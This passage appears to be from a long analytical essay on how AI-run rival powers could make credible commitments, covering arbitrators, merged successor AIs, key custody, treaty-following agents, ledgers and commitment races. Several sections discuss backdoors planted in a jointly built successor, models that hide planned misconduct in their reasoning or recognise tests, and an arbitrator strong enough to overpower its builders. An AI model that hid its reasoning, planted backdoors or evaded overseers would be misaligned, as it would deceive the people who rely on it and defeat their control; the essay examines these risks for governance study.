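| AI enforcer | all the powers | weapons | that it will apply the agreed rules and no others |

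### An arbitrator that verifies without punishing

Leskelä considers an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than any of the parties. It would examine each party and report whether that party really intends to keep its promises, but it would not punish anyone. A power that dislikes having an overseer might still accept the arbitrator, because it only has to believe that it will benefit on average from being able to make credible promises. If several powers of similar ability built the arbitrator together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it.

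A report can deter cheating even if the arbitrator never acts on it, because the other powers can respond by breaking the rule too. The arbitrator replaces the inspectors, so it needs the same detection rates as they did.

Leskelä is unsure how much more capable than the parties the arbitrator would have to be, since even a huge advantage might not let it interpret an untidy neural network. She expects it to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as a system's origins and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. But each power controls most of the records of its own system's training, so the arbitrator would probably have to watch the training as well.

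Leskelä regards the amount of computing power the arbitrator needs as a major weakness. Suppose three equal powers build it from computers they already own, and it needs *k* times the computing power each of them has left. Each must give up *k*/(*k* + 3) of its computers, which is 40% if *k* is 2 and 77% if *k* is 10. The arbitrator would also have to grow as the powers improved their own systems. However, she suggests that they might need it only for an unstable early period, until they had made their most valuable agreements. If they lent it their computers for one week a year, even the larger arbitrator would use only about 1.5% of their annual computing. That seems acceptable for a few votes on irreversible projects.

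The arbitrator's own power is more worrying. A system that ran permanently on 77% of all the computers might be able to overpower the three states that built it. Leskelä assumes it would probably have no goals of its own, but the powers want an arbitrator because they cannot read complex systems, so they could not confirm this by examining it. They would have to rely on having watched each other build it.

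A network of partial trust might take fewer resources. In Leskelä's example, A and B share many software modules, and B and C share a history. A and C cannot read each other, but they can verify an agreement through B. She mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing the gains from cooperation when some parties can communicate only through others. If a deal between A and C is worth 6 and needs B to vouch for both sides, the formula gives each of the three 2. But B might gain more by lying. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that a mediator can take bribes for false reports at no risk if no single party can prove the cheating.

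An arbitrator would at least help more with promises than with threats. Leskelä points out that a power can prove a threat is sincere only if its target takes part in the verification process, which the target can refuse to do.

### A successor with combined goals

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they may miss good deals because one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder for the owners to ensure that managers serve their interests. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AI systems than for companies. Two AIs would together build a third that pursued a weighted combination of their goals, and would give it all their assets. They would need to check the new AI only while building it. Dai's later essay *Strategic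 implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, perhaps by merging in this way.

A merger removes the main weakness of a program equilibrium, which is that a power can submit one program and act on another. Suppose each power may hand over its forces and laboratories to a joint program, which follows the rule only if both have done so. As with CliqueBot, joining is then never worse than always breaking the rule, if the program works as agreed. Because the program controls those assets, neither power can use them otherwise after the vote.

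The powers would still have to agree on the weights. Suppose a project is worth +0.5 to A and −1.2 to B. If the successor weights both equally, it values the project at −0.35 and does not pursue it. If A's weight is above about 71%, it does. Each power would therefore bargain hard over its weight and exaggerate how much it cares about each outcome, because doubling all the values it reports has the same effect as doubling its weight.

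Weighted goals also cannot express every fair bargain. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, observed that two AIs that follow standard decision theory may refuse to merge into an AI that also follows it, but agree to merge into one that does not. Suppose that, in the earlier case of an indivisible territory, A and B would both accept a fair coin toss. If their weights differ, a successor that follows the theory always gives the territory to the power with the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it values a coin toss as much as either outcome, so it has no reason to toss the coin. To be sure of a toss, the powers would have to build a successor that preferred the toss to both outcomes, which standard decision theory rules out. They would also have to stop it from wanting another toss once it saw the result.

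One builder could sabotage the successor, for example by planting a backdoor that made it favour that builder. This risk is smaller than with a system that a rival built alone, because each power can see the code and training data, keep its own record of every step and help choose the random numbers, whereas an outside inspector must make sense of a finished system. But a power with better engineers might still choose a training method whose effects only it understood. Joint construction also doesn't prevent mistakes that all the builders share. If nobody knows how to train a system to hold a particular combination of goals, the powers could monitor each other perfectly and still hand everything to a successor that none of them wanted.

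Whichever power transfers its assets first is also exposed until the other follows. If the powers took turns to transfer 1% at a time, either could gain at most 1% of the other's assets by stopping early. This should work well for money or computers, but a few hidden nuclear weapons could matter more than everything their owner had handed over, and that owner would still be armed after the merger had disarmed everyone else.

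Governments may also want to remain able to correct or shut down their AI systems. A system that accepts correction from its own government cannot easily merge with one that does not, or with one that answers to somebody else. In a more modest version, the joint successor would have authority only over irreversible steps, and the powers would remain separate in everything else.

### Three keys, of which any two open the lock

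In joint custody, the powers put a dangerous capability behind a lock that opens only when enough of them agree. For example, A, B and C might each hold a key, with any two keys opening the lock. The capability might be the weights of an AI model that can design new organisms, or the equipment needed to release one.

Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to divide a digital key in this way. Suppose the key is 7 and the arithmetic wraps round at 11, like a clock with 11 hours. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a secret random step, say 5, and adds it to the key once for A, twice for B and three times for C. The totals are 12, 17 and 22, which wrap round to give A a share of 1, B a share of 6 and C a share of 0. A and B can subtract A's share from B's to find the step, then subtract the step from A's share to recover the key. A alone learns nothing about the key, because a share of 1 fits every possible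 key if the step is unknown. Real schemes use much larger numbers.

But once two powers have recovered a key, either could keep it and open the lock alone next time. A safer lock would require two new signatures each time, and these would authorize only one particular use of the capability.

Under two-of-three custody, if each power signs only when its own estimate is positive, the lock opens for exactly the projects that the median rule would approve. Requiring all three signatures would correspond to unanimity, and requiring only one would bring back the unilateralist's curse.

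In the earlier example, a single power that ignored the median rule raised the chance of a bad project from 6.8% to about 18%. Under joint custody, a power that loses the vote cannot open the lock alone, so the chance stays at 6.8%. A great advantage over mutual inspection is that the other powers don't need to know whether that power wants to cheat or how its decision system works.

But an outvoted power can try to buy a second signature. Suppose the estimates are +0.5 for A, −1.2 for B and −1.6 for C, and the project would also give A a private prize worth 3. A could pay B 1.5 to sign. After the payment, A would gain 2 and B would gain 0.3, while C would lose 1.6. The median rule has the same weakness, because A could pay B to report a positive estimate. Requiring all three signatures would protect C, but the powers would then reject about 40% of the good projects, and any power could demand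 payment for its consent.

Theft is another risk. If each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen, an outsider has a 0.7% chance of getting two of them. A power that already holds one key needs only one more and has a 9.8% chance of getting it, so the powers should protect their keys mainly from each other.

Custody fails if someone has a copy of the capability. Model weights fit on a few disks, so a power that trained a model before putting it into custody could easily keep a copy. The powers could prevent this more reliably if they trained the model together at a site that the weights never left. Even then, one of them might build a similar model elsewhere, so they would still need a way to look for hidden projects.

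### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Powers that want to keep their AI systems separate could each limit their own system. Economists have studied a similar practice called strategic delegation, in which a principal appoints someone with different incentives to act for it. Leskelä mentions a manager whose task is to keep a company in its market regardless of profit. A competitor can't expect such a manager to give way when profits fall. But she notes that the appointment must be credible, and that an AI delegate may be no easier to interpret than the system that appointed it.

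*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a delegate that is loyal to its state but will not breach a designated treaty. It extends an earlier proposal for AI agents that obey domestic law. One reason for the treaty exception is that a loyal but lawless agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its state. Other states could not tell this from a deliberate betrayal, so even an honest government would struggle to make a credible promise. The article also cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat on someone's behalf much more often than humans did.

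In the simplest version, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes an action:

1. It checks whether the goal or any planned step might conflict with the treaty.
2. It finds the provisions it might breach and works through the plausible readings of each one.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty names, and it ranks the readings.
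4. It judges whether the probability of a breach is within the level of legal risk that the parties accept.
5. If the probability is too high, it refuses and may suggest another plan. Otherwise it can go ahead.

A full legal analysis of every action would take too much computing. The article suggests that agents could reuse the reasoning of other agents that have faced similar cases, or use rough rules to decide when they need a full analysis, much as people rarely consult a lawyer before acting.

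To implement a shared decision rule, the treaty would forbid any irreversible step that the median of the parties' estimates had not approved. If A lost a vote and its government ordered the project anyway, A's agents would refuse. They could also recognise irreversible steps that nobody had thought to list, which are the main weakness of the veto program described earlier. But the parties would have to set a very low limit on the risk of breach allowed for each action. If the limit were 5%, an agent could take 100 actions with a 4% risk each and have a 98% chance of committing at least one breach.

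### Whose reading of the treaty counts

*Treaty-Following AI* offers two ways for agents to interpret a treaty. They could apply the usual rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which require an interpreter to read the words in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and to consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. Alternatively, the parties could write their own definitions and rules of interpretation and set up a tribunal to settle doubtful cases and rule on hypothetical ones in advance.

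A tribunal seems the better choice for irreversible steps. The article acknowledges that states would probably want agents that choose whichever defensible reading of a treaty favours them. Two such agents could sincerely follow the same treaty and still disagree about whether a project was irreversible. The agents could instead refuse every doubtful project until the tribunal ruled, so a disagreement would cause a delay rather than a breach.

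The usual rules also give states a reason to manipulate the evidence. An agent that searches the internet for how governments have applied a treaty may find material that one of them planted. The article describes a network of pro-Russian websites and accounts that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could similarly spread false accounts of what the parties had long accepted as lawful. Restricting agents to an authenticated set of records would remove much of this risk.

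Current models do well at some legal tasks. Judges at a 2025 international law competition for students gave AI-written submissions average to superior scores without knowing their origin. They praised the submissions' organisation but found the legal analysis weaker. In another experiment, language models correctly described how to establish a rule of customary international law. When the researchers asked how the models had reached their own answers, they found that the models had used a general literature search instead of that method.

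The second experiment exposes a problem for the whole mechanism, because the agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it decides. *Treaty-Following AI* cites evidence that models trained not to plan misconduct openly can learn to hide the plans and continue the misconduct. It suggests that states might not need faithful reasoning if they tested the agents until they were satisfied with the conclusions. Such testing may be enough for ordinary treaties, but it reveals little about how an agent will behave in a rare and important vote if the agent can recognise tests.

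### Checking a rival's treaty-following agents

The article claims that a commitment based on treaty-following agents would need less intrusive inspection than other commitments, because the agents would comply without anyone monitoring every government order. But it concedes that, instead of asking whether foreign officials will order a breach, a state would have to verify that foreign agents follow the treaty and will continue to do so.

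The article suggests checking that nobody has changed an approved model's weights, and measuring whether a data centre uses more energy than the agents' written reasoning would explain. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgements with those of an independent agent. The server could also supply the treaty restrictions. All of this relies on attestation or similar methods to show which system is running. Confirming that an agent has the approved weights does not show whether those weights will make it obey, so the problem of reading a neural network remains.

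To keep the treaty in force through updates, the parties could require each generation of agents to ensure that the next one also follows it. But the agents would then need wide access to their government's networks and AI research, and the article warns that this access could be dangerous if they were badly aligned.

Dividing a project among many agents might defeat the mechanism even if every agent were honest. One agent might order the materials, another write the control software and a third schedule the release, and each might conclude that its own part was lawful. The agents would need to share enough information to judge the project as a whole, and a government that wanted to break the rule would try to stop them from sharing it.

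An agent might also argue that the treaty does not bind it because only states are parties. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests naming the covered agents in the treaty's text. It also argues that a state should answer for its agents' acts under the existing law of state responsibility, without giving the agents legal personhood. This would settle who was to blame for a breach, but assigning blame afterwards would not undo an irreversible step. The article considers present agents too unreliable for direct use and intends the scheme for more capable successors.

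### Promises on a shared ledger

A shared ledger, or blockchain, is a record that many computers keep in identical copies and update by common rules. Some ledgers run programs called smart contracts, which can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations in the cryptocurrency industry, argue that AI agents could use such contracts to make credible promises. They point out that these systems already face determined opponents with millions or billions of dollars at stake, whereas most research on cooperation between AIs assumes that commitments hold.

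Two powers in the Prisoner's Dilemma could each lock a deposit in a contract that pays it to the other power if the depositor breaks the rule. With the original payoffs, a deposit worth more than 1 would be enough to deter betrayal if the contract detected every breach. If a successful betrayal yielded 20 and the contract detected only half of all breaches, the deposit would have to be worth more than 36.

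The contract binds a digital asset well because the record on the ledger determines who owns it. When the operators update the record, the asset changes hands, and the previous owner has no chance to object. An army or a laboratory is outside the ledger. A contract can record that a division must stay in its barracks, but it cannot hold the soldiers there. The contract also depends on someone to report whether they have left, and a false report would cause an honest power to lose its deposit or let a cheat keep its own. Sun and colleagues identify the same general weakness, that a commitment can execute perfectly on inputs that do not match the real world.

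The ledger's operators can also cheat. The operator who adds the next entries may see what others have submitted and place its own transaction ahead of theirs. Suppose power A controlled this step during a vote and saw that B had submitted +0.3 and C −1.2. A would know that any positive estimate of its own would approve the project. The powers could prevent this by first submitting only a fingerprint of each estimate combined with a random number, then revealing the estimates once all the fingerprints were on the ledger. The random number stops anyone from working out an estimate by testing guesses against its fingerprint. A power that refused to reveal its estimate would count as voting no.

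Sun and colleagues note that most working systems watch for misconduct and penalise it afterwards, because full cryptographic proofs require more resources. They warn that this approach works badly if a single violation can bring an enormous payoff, and mention incidents that caused losses of $20 million. An irreversible project is an extreme example, since the payoff might exceed any deposit its owner could afford.

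A ledger binds even digital assets only as long as its operators want it to. The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum ledger, raised about $150 million in ether, the ledger's currency, in 2016. That June, an attacker noticed that the contract paid out withdrawals before it reduced the investor's balance. By repeating a withdrawal before the balance changed, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million. The contract's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks. In July, most of Ethereum's operators and users adopted a new version of the ledger, which moved the ether to a contract that let investors reclaim it. A minority who thought the original record should stand kept running the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

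The reversal showed that a large enough majority could cancel what a contract had done. If A, B and C ran a ledger by themselves, B and C could agree to rewrite it and take A's deposit. A ledger with thousands of operators in many countries would be harder to rewrite, though a powerful state could pressure the operators within its borders.

Automatic physical devices can extend a commitment beyond the ledger. Leskelä mentions Soviet nuclear control systems, presumably designed so that sensors alone could trigger retaliation. The Soviet government told outsiders little about them, which weakened their value as a deterrent. Nuclear forces have also come close to launching by mistake because of unforeseen details, such as unusual weather. Leskelä thinks simple devices suit destructive threats better than they suit complex agreements to cooperate. A lock that stays closed by default seems a safer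 use of automation, because an error only delays a project.

### An AI enforcer for rivals who give up their weapons

The 2026 essay *freeing thucydides* would go further than a ledger by giving an AI system control of the weapons themselves. Its title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. The essay credits its central idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and describes itself as speculative.

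The argument starts from the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. Within a country, the state enforces contracts between citizens. The American states once created a federal government with power over all of them, but rival great powers have never had an institution they trusted enough to arm. There might be much stronger guarantees that an AI enforcer would follow a fixed set of rules than there are for any human institution. If no rival could be sure of winning the competition over advanced AI, all of them would gain by handing their weapons to such a system in exchange for a share of the future.

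The essay argues that even rivals with opposite goals should prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight, unless they value each other's losses for their own sake. It accepts that a rival could sabotage a jointly trained system and that every method of verification needs verifying, but argues that the powers need only enough verification to make the agreement better than the alternative. Advanced AIs could inspect each other's weights, train a successor together or hold weights in joint custody, and large-scale concealment is difficult. Leaders might also come to trust such a deal because the AI systems negotiating it would already be running their armed forces. The essay offers only a guess, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could construct these agreements.

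The earlier example of a rising state A and a declining state B supports the claim about imperfect verification. B could expect 5 from attacking now, and a permanent 55% of the benefits would be worth 5.5 to it. Suppose an enforcer upholds this division with probability *e*. If it fails, B receives its 55% this year but only a tenth of the benefits afterwards, worth 1.45 in total. B prefers the agreement if

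5.5*e* + 1.45(1 − *e*) ≥ 5,

so *e* must be at least 88%. If A offers 70% instead, which still leaves A no worse off than war would, the enforcer needs to hold with a probability of only 63%. A can therefore make up for a less reliable enforcer with a better offer.

In a reply to *freeing thucydides*, a reader objects that rising stakes could instead lead a power to strike first because it finds the risk of losing intolerable. The reader argues that the essay needs to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the danger that one actor takes everything. The essay concedes that faster change usually makes commitment problems worse, and that one actor might gain a decisive advantage while the others are still negotiating.

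Higher stakes can make a first strike less attractive, because war is also a gamble. Suppose that losing control of its future would reduce B's payoff by a further 20, whether through a lost war or a failed enforcer. If B has a 60% chance of winning a war now, attacking is worth 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −3. The enforcer protecting B's 55% share then needs only a 65% chance of holding, down from 88%. But if B has a 90% chance of winning now, the higher stakes raise the required reliability from 86% to 89%, even if A offers B 90% of the benefits.

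The objection is therefore most serious when one side can be almost sure of winning if it strikes first. AI might create such an opportunity, for example by enabling a cyberattack that disabled a rival's forces before they could respond. A power with that ability would be reluctant to spend years building a joint enforcer. The powers would have a better chance if they first agreed to protect each other's ability to survive a first strike, which would give them time to build and test the enforcer. They would also need to be careful about whose interests it served. According to the essay, leaders whose AIs were loyal to them personally could divide everything among themselves, perhaps permanently.

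## Choosing the rule, and changing it later

Even if A and B could verify each other's commitments perfectly, they would still have to choose a rule. Suppose they agree to carry out an irreversible project only if the weighted average of the values they place on it is positive. Each power has a reason to want more weight, just as it would when choosing the goals of a joint successor.

### A choice among many equilibria

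Suppose that A gains 0.1 from each percentage point of weight it holds, compared with having no rule. B gains the same from each point up to 60% but nothing beyond that, because 60% is enough to block every project it fears. Equal weights are worth 5 to each power. Giving A 90% of the weight is worth 9 to A and 1 to B.

The folk theorems allow both outcomes. For example, both powers might submit a program that gives A 90% of the weight if the two texts match, and otherwise leaves both free to act alone. B gains 1 by submitting this program and nothing by submitting another, so it has no reason to deviate.

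Threats widen the range. If each power can impose sanctions that reduce the other's payoff by 3, one equilibrium gives B no weight and has it pay A a tribute worth 2. B would be better off if the two had never negotiated, but it accepts because it would lose 3 by refusing. Other equilibria harm both powers. For example, their programs might keep mild sanctions in place permanently, reducing each power's payoff by 1, and impose full sanctions on any power that submits a different text. Neither power could gain by deviating alone, although each would be better off by 6 with equal weights.

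Talking probably lets the powers avoid outcomes that are bad for both. Choosing between a 50% and a 90% weight for A is much harder, because whatever one power gains, the other loses. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) call equilibrium selection, the question of which equilibrium the players will reach, "an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem".

An appeal to fairness may not settle it either. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the outcome with the largest product of the two powers' gains. Here that means equal weights, which give each power a gain of 5 and a product of 25. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each power the same fraction of the most it could gain. A could gain at most 10 and B at most 6, so A receives 62.5% of the weight, and the gains are 6.25 for A and 3.75 for B. Both standards are respectable, and each power can sincerely prefer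 the one that gives it more.

### Commitment races

A could try to settle the matter by committing first. If it binds itself to accept no less than 90% of the weight, and B learns of this before making any commitment, B does best to accept the remaining 10%. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this gives agents who care only about consequences a strong reason to commit as early as possible. He compares them to two drivers heading towards each other in a game of Chicken, where the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Who counts as first depends on whether one party learns of the other's commitment while it can still adapt its own, and not necessarily on who committed earlier.

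The danger is that each power will commit without knowing what the other has done. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand for more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they cannot avoid a war.

The same could happen with voting weights. Suppose A binds itself to accept no less than 62.5% and B no less than 50%, and each will impose sanctions on a rival that demands too much. The demands add up to 112.5%, so no rule satisfies both and each power ends up at −3. If either had given way completely, A would have gained at least 5 and B at least 3.75. Perfect verification would only confirm to each power that the other could not back down.

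*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, points out that a delay in verification alone can cause a collision. Suppose each power commits at a random moment in the same 30 days, and the other needs three days to confirm the commitment. There is a 19% chance that both will commit before either has confirmed the other's commitment. Cutting the delay to one day reduces this to about 7%. But if both powers rush to commit in the first few hours, even a one-day delay makes a collision certain. A waiting period before any commitment becomes binding would help, provided both powers had already agreed to observe it.

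Kokotajlo argues that even very capable systems might commit before they were wise enough to do it well, because they would weigh the benefits of further thought against the advantage of moving first. All would benefit if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He also gives reasons why damaging threats, though fairly rare among people, might be more common among AI systems. An AI system could bind itself simply by altering its code, and it might be harder to retaliate against. Such threats are also more common where no authority stands above the parties, as among states. Still, he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

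A reader of CLR's agenda suggests that clever agents could adopt a policy that makes excessive demands unprofitable without always refusing them. If B considers 50% fair and A demands 62.5%, B could accept with 79% probability and otherwise refuse. A then expects 0.79 × 6.25 = 4.94, slightly less than the 5 it would gain from equal weights. The agenda's author answers that this deters only a rival that expects the policy, and a rival might already have committed itself, believing that B would give way. In April 2025 the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offered a solution for superintelligent systems. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

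### Safe Pareto improvements

If two powers cannot agree on what each should get, they may still agree to make a clash less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that are certain to be Pareto improvements, meaning that they leave nobody worse off, even if nobody can predict how the parties would have bargained.

In the main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a representative, who may demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. The table gives the first country's payoff and then the second's.

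| | Demand, army | Yield, army | Demand, no army | Yield, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Yield, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Yield, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country always does better with an army than without one, so the representatives will choose from the four outcomes at the top left. If both demand the desert, the result is a war that costs each country 3. The countries can prevent this as follows:

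1. Each tells its representative to choose only between the two options without an army.
2. Each also tells its representative to treat a clash of demands as if it cost 3, although its true payoff is now +1.
3. The representatives then face exactly the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands as before.
4. If both demand the desert, the countries receive 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome gives them what it would have given them anyway.

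Let Π(*G*) be the outcome that the representatives reach in game *G*, and let *u* be the countries' true payoffs. A modified game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if it is certain that *u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every country. The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It holds whatever the probability of war. If each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war would follow in one case in 16, and the change would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

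Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other's, as in a program equilibrium. Otherwise one country could keep its army and gain 5 from the other's restraint. A and B could use the same method to negotiate voting weights. Their negotiating systems would have to bargain as if incompatible demands led to sanctions, because otherwise they would have less reason to moderate their demands. If the demands were incompatible, the powers would temporarily ban all irreversible projects instead of imposing sanctions.

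A surrogate goal applies the idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. For example, A might design its system to make the same concessions to save an empty barge as to save a warship and its crew. If the barge is easier to sink, B has a reason to threaten it instead of the warship. B can demand as much as before, but nobody dies if B carries out the threat.

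The powers could also write the improvement into their programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes renegotiation programs, which each work out what would happen if every party followed its original plan. If all the programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow the original plans. With the clashing demands above, both programs might propose a 56% weight for A, which is worth 5.6 to A and 4.4 to B. Under certain assumptions, each party will want to use a version of this method that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded everything the other demanded. Here that guarantees A at least 5 and B at least 3.75.

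### Promises that others can check afterwards

A rival cannot easily confirm that a negotiating system treats a harmless clash as a disaster, because that depends on how the system makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore study promises whose breach would show in a party's actions. The simplest is a promise not to use certain options. In their example, Alice is negotiating a contract with Bob and can hide loopholes in it, so Bob insists on a simple contract that is worse for both. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. For every combination of high, medium and low demands, both payoffs are then 1 higher than they would be without the promise.

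Parties can also promise to settle a dispute through a token game. Suppose two countries claim a newly navigable seaway, each either by announcement or by sending its navy. If only one sends its navy, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. If neither does, they receive 2 each, and if both do, they fight and receive −10 each. Instead of acting, the countries promise to carry out a particular lottery for each pair of choices, then write their choices on paper and reveal them at the same time.

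| Choices on paper | Payoffs without the token game | Average payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2, so the countries should make the same choices as before, and nobody does worse on average. The extra value comes from outcomes in which one country controls the whole seaway, including the other's established waters. Such an outcome is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and a lottery decides which country wins. Since the countries make the choices themselves, nobody has to inspect how they think.

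The token game still carries a risk of war. When both powers choose to send navies, they toss a coin and fight if it lands one way. The risk has to remain because the powers know their true payoffs and would play differently if a clash were harmless. They must also be willing to start a war over a coin toss. Checking for a breach afterwards is enough only if punishment can still deter one, which is doubtful for an irreversible step.

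Some disputes have no useful token game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in a game between two players, none exists if at least two of the likely outcomes have different payoffs and no lottery could improve either outcome for one player without hurting the other. The desert dispute meets this condition. If one country gets the desert peacefully, for example, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and no outcome or lottery gives the countries more than 2 in total. Any formula of the form *mv* + *b* would have to leave both 2 and 0 unchanged, so it would also leave −3 unchanged. Dividing voting weights has the same problem if every division is already efficient.

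The powers could do better if each could prove what it would otherwise have done, because they could then promise to replace a war that would have happened with a peaceful outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that this works whenever one of the likely outcomes is inefficient, but they consider the ability to reveal a default plan a strong assumption. Powers run by AI systems may be unusually able to satisfy that assumption, since they could fix a bargaining program in advance and run it in front of each other to see what demands it would have produced. They would still have to verify that nobody wrote the program expecting its outcome to be replaced.

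This last difficulty affects most safe Pareto improvements. If A expects renegotiation to protect it from sanctions, it risks little by demanding 90% instead of 62.5%. B's guarantee then falls from 3.75 to 1, so B may refuse to take part. CLR's agenda considers requiring that a power's demands not depend on whether its rival joins the scheme, or on whether the power expects it to join. The agenda does not settle which condition is necessary or how to meet it.

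The powers must also choose among the possible improvements. If A's renegotiation program proposes a 60% weight for A and B's proposes 52%, the programs do not match and the sanctions go ahead. The powers are therefore bargaining again, although over a narrower range. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) continues the search for ways to compare games without predicting which equilibrium the players will reach. Even with a safe improvement on the usual instructions, a power might have done better with quite different instructions, such as telling its representative never to yield.

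Early decisions could also rule out these methods. CLR's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if no human were left to ask. The agenda says that powerful systems will probably discover such methods themselves, but that they may have made incompatible commitments by then. It seems sensible for powers to agree early on what happens if their demands clash, and to commit to the demands themselves as late as possible.

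### Expiry, amendment and new arguments

Any rule the powers choose will probably contain mistakes, so they need a way to change it. But if a power can change the rule whenever it loses a vote, the rule binds nobody. An expiry date is a simple compromise. Suppose a forbidden project is worth 20 to a power if carried out now, and the power values each year's benefits at 0.9 of the previous year's. If the rule expires in five years, carrying out the project then is worth 20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8 today. The option of waiting makes the power less tempted to break the rule now, but it may prepare the project and carry it out on the day the rule ends.

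What happens if the powers fail to renew the rule affects how much leverage each has in negotiating the renewal. If they are free to act alone, the power with the most projects ready can demand a larger weight in return for signing again. If all irreversible steps remain forbidden until everyone agrees, the most cautious power has the advantage. The second arrangement seems safer for irreversible steps, since delaying a good project usually does less harm than carrying out a bad one that nobody can undo. But a power facing an urgent threat might have a good reason to object.

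The powers could instead allow amendments that enough of them support. Suppose there are nine powers, and each has an 80% chance of supporting a useful correction and a 20% chance of supporting a harmful amendment, independently of the others.

| Votes needed to amend | Useful correction passes | Harmful amendment passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 2% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 9 | 13% | less than one in a million |

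Requiring seven votes blocks nearly all harmful amendments and lets most corrections through at the first attempt. Requiring unanimity would preserve most mistakes, at least for a while. These numbers would be less reassuring if the powers' AI systems shared blind spots. With only three powers, a two-thirds requirement gives no extra protection, because any two powers can both win a vote and rewrite the rule.

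An amendment should apply only to projects that nobody has yet proposed, so that the powers judge it knowing less about whom it will favour. The powers must also update their programs at the same time, since a program that compares texts would treat an early update as a breach. To avoid this, the powers could include a clause in each program that accepts a new text on an agreed date if it carries enough signatures.

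Neither method helps with an argument that nobody considered when signing. The powers that clashed over voting weights might have avoided sanctions if each had promised to reconsider on learning that the other sincerely followed a different standard of fairness. A commitment could allow for such cases by making any change depend on what its maker would have signed if it had known the argument. Losing a decision would not by itself justify a change, because every power knew when it signed that it might lose.

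A human government could easily abuse this exception by producing a new argument after every lost vote. AI-governed powers might limit the abuse by storing a sealed copy of each system as it was when they signed. They could show the new argument to these copies without saying which project was at stake, and allow the exception only if all the copies accepted the argument. However, a power might craft an argument that exploits a weakness in the old copies. The exception would be safer if it could only add restrictions or delay a project, and never permit one that the vote had rejected.

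### Powers that rewrite themselves or outgrow the others

If a system can bind itself by changing its code, it or its owner may be able to remove the commitment the same way. Each new version could also contain a backdoor. The speculative essay *Proof of Collusion* suggests that one AI might let another retrain it under encryption, which would keep the first AI's design secret. The second AI would specify the training procedure, which might remove hidden behaviour. The essay does not show that this would work, and letting a rival retrain the system that runs its defence would be a great risk for a power. It would be simpler to keep the small veto program fixed while the advisers around it change, and to require every party to sign any new version of it.

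Even if nobody changes any code, a power that grows much stronger can demand better terms. The others would foresee this when signing, which is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described.

The parties could tie the weights to some measure of strength, so that a growing power has less reason to leave, but this rewards growth. If A and B each have 100 units of computing power and weights are proportional to computing power, A can raise its share from 50% to 67% by adding another 100 units. B has the same incentive, and if both add 100 units, their weights are equal again and both have spent heavily. Fixed weights avoid this race but are harder to maintain as the powers grow less equal in strength. A physical lock that needs B's signature can hold A to the rule for longer, until A can rebuild the locked capability elsewhere.

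### Agreements against outsiders

Whatever makes commitments credible also works for commitments that harm other people. Suppose A, B and C vote on two projects:

| | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First project | +3 | −1 | −4 |
| Second project | −1 | +3 | −4 |

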